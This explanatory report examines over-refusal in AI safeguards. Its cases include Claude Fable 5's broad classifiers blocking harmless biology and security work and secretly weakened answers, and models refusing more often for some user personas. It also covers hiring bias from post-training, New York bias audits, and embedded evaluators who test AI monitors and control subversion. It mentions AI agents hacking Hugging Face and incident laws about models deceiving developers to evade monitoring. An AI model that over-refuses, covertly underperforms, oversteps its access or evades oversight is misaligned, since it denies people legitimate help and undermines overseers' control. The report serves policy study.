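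| System | Share of real queries refused | Serious breaches per million attack queries | Computing cost (previous system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| Question and answer judged together | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| The same, in two stages | 0.036% | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Between the top and bottom rows, refusals fell by about a third and breaches by almost three-quarters. A better classifier can therefore reduce both kinds of mistake, as the theory predicts. The last step, however, which added the probe, lowered breaches and the computation needed but raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%. The breach rate in the bottom row comes from a single successful attack in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could be rather different.

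A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, including queries that the system was right to refuse. This barely affects most users. But Cunningham and colleagues noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so an average over all traffic is a poor guide to how often the system refuses a chemist's harmless requests.

### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

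Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader filters than before. Two months earlier, it had withheld a similarly powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Previous filters had blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. Fable 5's filters covered most requests about biology and chemistry, as well as cybersecurity and *distillation*, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that the narrower filters were enough, and that it preferred an overly broad filter to a later release.

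When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. This rerouting was milder than a refusal because the user still got an answer. Anthropic said it happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

Another filter limited help with building cutting-edge AI models, at first by secretly weakening Fable 5's answers. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even AI safety experts who usually side with the company objected, and it apologised and promised to make the limit visible within about a day. Users who can see the limit can at least look for help elsewhere.

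The 5% average was low because most people do not ask Claude about biology. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The day after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Fable 5 answered the same question normally soon afterwards. Claburn (2026) reported similar complaints from other customers in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

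Some flagged requests only mentioned biology. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite salmon in another programming language. Salmon is a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA-sequencing data. Fable 5 flagged the request immediately, although older Claude models had managed the same kind of task for other software from the same laboratory. The filter delayed the rewrite, but Patro eventually completed it.

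Fable 5's filters block more of security workers' ordinary work. Anthropic intends them to block penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's system with permission to find its weaknesses. The company reasons that only context separates this from a crime, and that it cannot yet limit access to people it trusts. The filters also block a large share of lower-risk tasks, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. They are meant to allow debugging, installing patches and analysing malware, but sometimes block these by mistake.

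Anthropic's filter against catastrophic cyberattacks conflicts with efforts to stop the hacking that already happens, because defenders use some of the techniques it blocks. But the filter is also meant to block ransomware and stalkerware (software that abusive partners use to spy on people), so it should reduce some everyday abuse. This benefit is inferred from what the filter is meant to block, and Anthropic has not measured a fall in stalking. The filter doesn't cover scams that involve no malware, though Anthropic has separate filters for some of the topics it leaves out.

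As a precaution, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin is meant to limit the harm from small jailbreaks, since an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only requests that were probably safe anyway.

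Pressure on a developer can lead it to adopt filters that flag more harmless requests. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for over two weeks. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it considered the behaviour routine defensive work. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, but Anthropic did not say how much more often.

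By contrast, Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August. It rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. The company promised better answers about symptoms and laboratory results, and more help for clinicians, whom the first version seems to have hindered. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

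Those exclusions have remained through two further versions of the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* tells users of Fable 5.2 to expect frequent rerouting in cybersecurity, and still recommends against using the model for professional biology or drug development. The filters check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. In a November post on a genomics blog, *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, Turner (2026) praised the model but warned that anyone doing "real bio work" would probably run into a guardrail.

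### How researchers test for over-refusal

A test of over-refusal needs requests that look dangerous but are harmless. The classic example is *XSTest*, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, many of which use an alarming word in an innocent sense, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a program. It also has 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, since a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone. Llama 2, Meta's model at the time, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright with its standard instructions.

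Because people can write only so many such prompts, Cui and colleagues automated the process in *OR-Bench* (2024). A language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each as a harmless one that still looked suspicious, and a panel of other models then discarded any that remained unsafe. This produced 80,000 prompts, with a harder set of about 1,000. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings).

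That correlation would appear if most developers had simply chosen different cut-offs for refusing, so it does not mean that the trade-off is fixed. In *FalseReject* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that over-refusal was still common across 29 newer models, but that additional training on harmless questions that look suspicious substantially reduced it without making the models less safe overall.

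Public test prompts also become less useful for measuring over-refusal once developers use them to tune a filter. Sharma and colleagues used OR-Bench to help set their cut-offs, so a low over-refusal score on OR-Bench would be weak evidence about their filter. Tests also contain a far higher share of tricky prompts than ordinary traffic, so their refusal rates do not show how often a typical user will be refused.

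Ordinary tests of Fable 5 accidentally became tests of over-refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, collected independent testers' results.

| Tester or test | What happened to Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, a mix of ten tests | Weaker model answered about 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | Filters interrupted about 35% of tasks |
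| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Filters blocked nearly 100% |

How much blocked questions lower Fable 5's scores depends mostly on the subject. Vals AI scored the model twice, once letting a weaker model answer the blocked questions and once counting every block as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Businesses that use the model through Anthropic's API get no answer to blocked questions unless they set up the weaker model as a fallback themselves.

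These results predate the August update, but filters also affect newer models. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models a single question about how saponin, a soap-like plant chemical, breaks open human cells so that a laboratory can look for microbes in a patient's sample. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four models with downloadable weights answered, and Quick gave their best answers 85%, compared with 75% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. One of the answers that scored 85% cost five cents.

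One of the two researchers wrote and graded this single question, so it cannot establish how often Opus 5.5 refuses. It does show that a blocked researcher may have a good alternative. An attacker may have one too, and then the filter would only delay them both. The filter's protection depends on whether the freely available models would also help with the dangerous steps, which a question about soap does not test.

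### Whose harmless requests get blocked

Earlier filters for abusive language made more mistakes about some groups than others. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues found that a classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Most comments in its training data that used the word "gay" were insults, so the classifier had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. Adding harmless comments that used such words reduced the problem.

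Dialect caused similar errors. Sap and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets, partly because the people who labeled the training data had misread the dialect. A filter trained on such labels can repeat these errors even if its developers never mention race.

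A chatbot may also refuse a question because of who appears to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short biographies to questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus declined nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated person whose first language was not English, compared with 3.6% of the same questions without a biography.

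Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) found in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* that GPT-3.5 was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information when the user claimed to be young, female or Asian American. Some of those requests deserved a refusal, but a user's age or sex is a poor reason to refuse them.

All these experiments used older systems, and none tested a filter against weapons. The Constitutional Classifiers learn partly from translated and paraphrased examples, which may make them less sensitive to unusual wording. A refusal rate averaged over all users can't show whether they flag some dialects more often. For Fable 5, testers have measured a difference between subjects, with almost all of the burden falling on biology and security.

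Safeguards may also affect people with and without institutions behind them differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* invites teams whose legitimate work is affected to apply for adjusted safeguards in security and the life sciences. A pharmaceutical company can presumably complete such an application more easily than a student or an amateur. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" on its Opus models to avoid blocking legitimate work. That could spare established users many false positives and leave newcomers with more, but the company has not published rates for the two groups.

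Anthropic charges for many requests that its filters for biology, distillation and AI development block before any answer appears, so some users pay for harmless requests blocked by mistake. The charge is meant to discourage coordinated attacks. Anthropic does not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, where it admits that false positives are more common.

### What post-training does to hiring decisions

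Unlike a filter, post-training changes the model itself, so it can affect tasks that its developers were not thinking about. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (May 2026), using 29 models and 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They built candidate profiles from public labour-market data, with numerical qualifications and each candidate's sex, race and disability status explicitly stated, so that they could work out how much weight each model gave to every item.

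The most informative comparison used ten pairs of models. Each pair was a *base model*, trained only to predict text, and a version of the same model after post-training. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

These percentages look large because the starting points were small. The study reports both the percentage increases and the absolute changes, so readers can calculate the approximate gaps before and after.

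| Group, compared with otherwise identical candidates | Hiring rate before post-training | Hiring rate after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.6% higher | 13.5% higher |
| Black candidates | 1.9% higher | 10.0% higher |
| Disabled candidates | 3.4% lower | 8.4% lower |

Base models also gave almost no weight to qualifications, so they were hardly choosing between candidates at all. Post-training increased the weight on each qualification by 235 to 352%. Some of the growth in the demographic gaps might therefore be a side effect of making the models more responsive to the profile. That explanation cannot fully account for the advantages for women and Black candidates, which grew more than the qualification weights did. The disability penalty grew less than the qualification weights, so although a disabled candidate faces a larger gap after post-training, a smaller advantage in qualifications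 can make up for it.

Human employers have a worse record than the models on two of the three characteristics. In past experiments with fictitious applications, employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White candidates, and disabled candidates 41% fewer than equally qualified candidates without disabilities. Across all the post-trained models in the study, the disability penalty was about 6%. Replacing a typical recruiter with one of these models might help disabled applicants, even though post-training made the model less fair to them.

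The reason disability fares worse is less certain. Wang, Shen and Thaler looked for an explanation in Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose training data is fully public. They had a language model sort 110,295 examples from the safety portion of Olmo 3's post-training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, not far below race at 5.1% and gender at 5.8%. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

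In the larger Olmo model, post-training also shifted the representation of disability towards rejection in the final layer, while shifting race and gender towards acceptance. Both findings fit the idea that the model learned less about treating disabled people as equals because its training contained less about it. But this is a correlation within one model family. Adding the missing examples, retraining the model and repeating the hiring test would give much stronger evidence.

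The study measures post-training in general, including training to follow instructions, be polite and avoid prejudice, and does not isolate training against catastrophe. It gives no evidence that teaching a model to refuse questions about nerve agents makes it penalise disabled applicants, and even the safety examples in Olmo 3 cover much more than weapons. Citing the 152% as a harm caused by catastrophic-risk mitigation would therefore be a mistake.

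Earlier research had shown that training a model to behave well does not necessarily make it fair. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, examined *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. The preferences came from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. In small models of that period, this training improved scores on a test of moral judgement by about 31% but increased agreement with stereotypes by about 150%.

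Also in 2024, Hofmann and colleagues published *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* in Nature. They gave models texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked them to judge the writer. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to sentence them to death in hypothetical murder trials. Training with human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more favourable but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

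The hiring study used explicit statements of race, so its favourable result for Black candidates does not contradict the dialect study. A model could favour applicants labelled as Black and still mark down a cover letter in African American English. Indirect clues do not always count against Black applicants; the historically Black colleges in Karvonen and Marks's test did not. The effect of post-training seems to depend on which signal of race the model receives.

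### Can better-targeted filters avoid these costs?

Crude filters may be to blame for over-refusal, and better-targeted ones may protect against catastrophe while blocking fewer harmless requests. There is good evidence for part of this. The refusal rate of Anthropic's filters fell from 44% in the prototype to 1.74% in an improved version covering the same types of weapon, which also resisted a sample of the original attacks better. The 2026 successor also reduced both refusals and breaches. Fable 5's new biology classifier cut rerouting by 85%, a large gain, but Anthropic says only that it still "generally" triggers on harmful content and does not publish how many dangerous requests each version missed.

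Fable 5 is also the main evidence against the reply. In December 2025, Anthropic had a filter that refused 0.05% of queries. Six months later it released Fable 5, which rerouted requests in nearly 5% of sessions. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one session can contain many queries. If each query has an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a filter, about 1% of sessions with 20 queries will trigger it at least once. But most of the increase probably comes from Anthropic's decision to cover far more subjects. A developer can use better classifiers to reduce false positives or to widen protection, and Anthropic chose wider protection as its models became more dangerous.

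Even a perfect filter could not separate a harmless request from a dangerous one when the two are the same, because it could not tell the user's purpose from the text. Scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and a model that helps to design viral shells for gene therapy might also help to design a dangerous virus. The remaining option is to find out who is asking, so Anthropic now verifies some laboratories and security teams. Verification can restore professionals' access, but they must give up some privacy.

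Filters are more likely than safety training to avoid shifting a model's bias. Putting protection against weapons into a separate filter leaves less need for it in post-training, and the filter does not change how the model judges a CV. Sharma and colleagues also found that filters blocked far more attacks than safety training did. In a sample of attacks from their prize competition, safety training lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

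That benefit to job applicants is inferred from how filters work. It may be small or nonexistent, because nobody has established that training a model to refuse weapons questions changes its hiring decisions. Researchers could settle this by giving two copies of a base model the same post-training, except that only one learns to refuse weapons questions, and having both assess the same applicants. If the gaps between groups of applicants were the same in both models, developers could continue the refusal training without worrying about its effect on hiring, and look for the source of the disability penalty in the rest of post-training. In either case, it might help to edit the bias out of the model's internals, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender, though they did not try it on disability.

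## Independent audits under New York's hiring law and inside AI companies

Only a model's developer can grant the access needed to retrain it and see what changes, or to edit its internals. Job applicants and the wider public have to trust the company's results unless someone independent checks them. In an *audit*, outsiders examine a company's system or conduct to answer a stated question or see whether it meets a stated standard. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work on their premises and look for dangerous behaviour in their models.

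### What a New York bias audit computes

New York's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool", meaning software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

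The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each group, the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, because a tool can look fair on each and still disadvantage one combination. Suppose it selects these numbers from four groups of 100 candidates:

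| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 | 30 |
| White | 30 | 50 |

The selection rate is 40% for men, women, Black candidates and White candidates, so every ratio for sex or race alone is 1. But the ratio for Black women and for White men is 30/50 = 0.6.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 may go on using the tool, though it might face a claim under older discrimination laws. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of discrimination. The largest gap that Karvonen and Marks found in their simulated hiring was 12 percentage points, and a gap of that size could still meet the 0.8 threshold. If 50% of one group and 62% of the other get interviews, the ratio is 0.81. If the rates are 10% and 22%, the ratio is 0.45, so the result depends heavily on how selective the employer is.

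Impact ratios also ignore qualifications, so a low ratio can reflect differences between applicants rather than bias. Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem by comparing identical CVs, but the law does not require that. It also does not require auditors to look at age or disability, so the penalty that Wang, Shen and Thaler found for disabled candidates would not show up in a New York audit.

### Why so few audits are public

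For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may use no automated hiring tool, or may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, and the study's title refers to this uncertainty.

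The city's rules cover a hiring tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrides other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider the tool's score along with several other factors can therefore decide that it needs no audit.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers' discretion explains this too, since a company with bad results has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

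For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed people who worked under the law. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors who were hired struggled to obtain data from employers and software vendors.

The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review found that enforcement was also weak. The city department in charge had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the staff phoned the city's helpline with test questions about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls were misdirected.

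These studies counted documents and complaints but did not measure whether applicants got fairer decisions. That the law helps applicants is still an inference, based on the idea that employers will drop a tool rather than publish an embarrassing audit result.

### Researchers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI companies' arrangements are voluntary and grew out of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued afterwards that checks on a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. It wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators needed the same access as employees. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised something close to that.

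Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company compared it to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms below come from those announcements, from Transluce's and Apollo's own, and from the OpenAI documents that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

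| Evaluator | Access | Scope | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Risk assessments, so far on automated AI research and misaligned models | No veto for Anthropic, which can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and approved employees | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
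| METR at OpenAI | Saved copies, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning; a test of its monitors is planned | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions, and nothing on internal-only models |
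| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal computation | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public after redaction |

OpenAI's pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. If an OpenAI employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must bring in the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By early December, Nightingale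 researchers were warning that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching any definite finding, according to EconoTimes's *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Even under the more generous terms, the public can check little. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe much of the missing evidence in general terms. New York's bias audits have a different gap, since they publish figures but no verdict.

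METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Nobody was asked to look at bias or privacy

None of the announced scopes includes discrimination, users' privacy or harm to chatbot users. Transluce's comes closest, because a model that manipulates people can hurt users today. But Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests for manipulation and similar behaviour, and will not study what happened to actual users. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which precede public release.

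This follows an older pattern. OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-5 for long-running autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The titles on METR's list of updates since 2023 concern dangerous capabilities, sabotage, monitoring and company safety policies, and none mentions discrimination or users' privacy. METR is entitled to specialise. Anthropic also works, on narrower terms than METR's, with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and with the consultancy Accenture.

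However, one of the assessors OpenAI chose, Transluce, has interests wider than its assignment. It lists child safety among its research areas, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that affect users' wellbeing. The arrangement at OpenAI therefore has a clear scope gap, because at least one assessor could examine harm to users but the agreement assigns it other work.

### What both kinds of auditor need

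*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes levels of access that an auditor can have. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access lets the auditor examine the model's weights and activations and retrain it, which makes it easier to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. *Outside-the-box* access covers material beyond the model itself, including its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

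How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Arcuschin and colleagues found many hiring biases with black-box access alone. An auditor looking for a model's unknown objective has more use for deeper access, including interpretability tools. Access to information beyond the model itself matters for both kinds of audit. Auditors in Groves and colleagues' study could not get employers' data, and Apollo needs training records to judge whether training rewarded subversion.

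There is some evidence that outside auditors find weaknesses when given inside access. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had a similar result at Anthropic in March. These weaknesses were observed, but the effect of finding them on the chance of a catastrophe is inferred.

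Companies resist white-box access because a leak could expose the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface without giving them the weights, or having them work on site under legal obligations. OpenAI's protocols also provide for a secure environment on its premises.

Researchers who test a company's models without its invitation need legal protection, because terms of service often forbid what a safety test involves, such as trying to make a model produce prohibited content. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would commit developers not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, with an independent body such as a university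 helping to decide who qualifies.

People who investigate discrimination had the same trouble before chatbots existed. Some wanted to create fictitious profiles on job sites to see whether the sites treated them differently by race or sex. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal judge held that breaking a site's terms in this way was not by itself a crime under the main federal anti-hacking law. The site could still close the accounts, so a safe harbour would help these researchers as much as those who test whether chatbots give weapons advice.

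Independence is harder to arrange. New York bars auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer still chooses the auditor and normally pays the fee, so an auditor known for harsh findings may get less work. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, although OpenAI had to approve Transluce's staff. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work.

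Auditors also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared centre to pass each report to every developer whose model may have the same flaw. Transluce's policy shows how one channel might handle different harms. Transluce tells the developer about a serious security hole, such as a jailbreak that works on almost any forbidden question, before telling the public. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category, because keeping them secret at first helps less when no specific technical fix exists.

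### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also rely on employees who know where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

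The three researchers give a different account, as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR, one of those evaluators, was his job, and that the company told him the problem was how he had done it. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it as part of cross-company work. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The letter also warned that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

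Without the messages, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company may legitimately punish someone who leaks secrets, but an evaluator can learn little if staff fear that an honest answer will count as a leak. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people within the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not among those recipients. The provision also does not cover an employee who reports a biased product, though other whistleblower laws may.

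### Could one audit system serve both aims?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes audits in which the same auditors would examine loss of control and some of today's harms. The risks covered would include misuse and uncontrolled behaviour, along with theft of user data and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. The paper would grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited check of particular systems up to continuous verification that should hold even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

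Another standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluators, including a published policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce will use it to report the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. Such conditions do not depend on which harm the evaluator is studying. Anthropic plans to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Any rules that follow could also help bias auditors.

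The tests themselves are much harder to share. Mistral Small 24B looked almost fair in a simple hiring test, but showed a large bias once Karvonen and Marks added details about Meta to the prompt. An auditor at Mistral's offices might therefore have passed a model that was biased when an employer used it. The employer's prompt, cut-off and pool of applicants all affect the result, so a bias audit has to happen where the tool is used.

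Dangerous capability depends much more on the model. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent is dangerous whichever customer is using it, so one thorough examination can inform everybody. But Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and EconoTimes reports her warning that a test of the model alone may miss this.

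The number of audits also differs. A handful of companies build frontier models, and METR can place six people inside one of them for months. New York has thousands of employers, most of which could never accommodate such a team. Auditing them requires a cheap, standard test and a regulator who can find out which of them use hiring software.

METR could still run one useful bias test at OpenAI. It has access to copies of a model saved at different points in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. By giving each copy the same job applications with only the names changed, METR could see whether the training was making the model more biased, and at what point. METR would need little more access than it already has, but OpenAI would have to agree to widen the scope of METR's work.

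## Incident reporting and which harms the law makes companies report

Incident reporting starts from something that has already gone wrong, whereas an auditor can examine only the systems and questions that somebody has agreed to let them examine. In American aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses confidentially to NASA, whose analysts remove the names, look for patterns and warn the industry. A near miss often has the same causes as a crash, so airlines can correct a fault before it kills anyone.

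The incident reporting process for AI is meant to have four steps: detection, reporting, analysis and correction. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's server during a test. The developer has to detect the break-in through its monitoring and report it to a regulator. Engineers then work out how the agent got out. Finally, the developer closes the gap, and ideally the regulator warns other developers who may have the same one.

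*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, supported this kind of incident reporting, and SB 53 introduced it a few months later. Legislators wrote in the law's opening findings that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor AI's impacts after release, but the incidents they made companies report are only a small part of those impacts.

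### Who must report, to whom and how fast

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from 2 December 2027 |
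| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
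- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the clause on deception covers events that have not yet harmed anyone, so California's system leaves out most of the near misses that make aviation reporting useful. The developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the incident is one of the four kinds.

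New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was originally broader than the final law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered the theft of model weights and a model acting without a user's request. These incidents counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as they were evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Its list of reportable incidents is closer to California's, but it kept a much shorter reporting deadline than California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The two states also share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Companies may not have to file everything twice for long, since New York's new office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard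 for incident reporting (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*).

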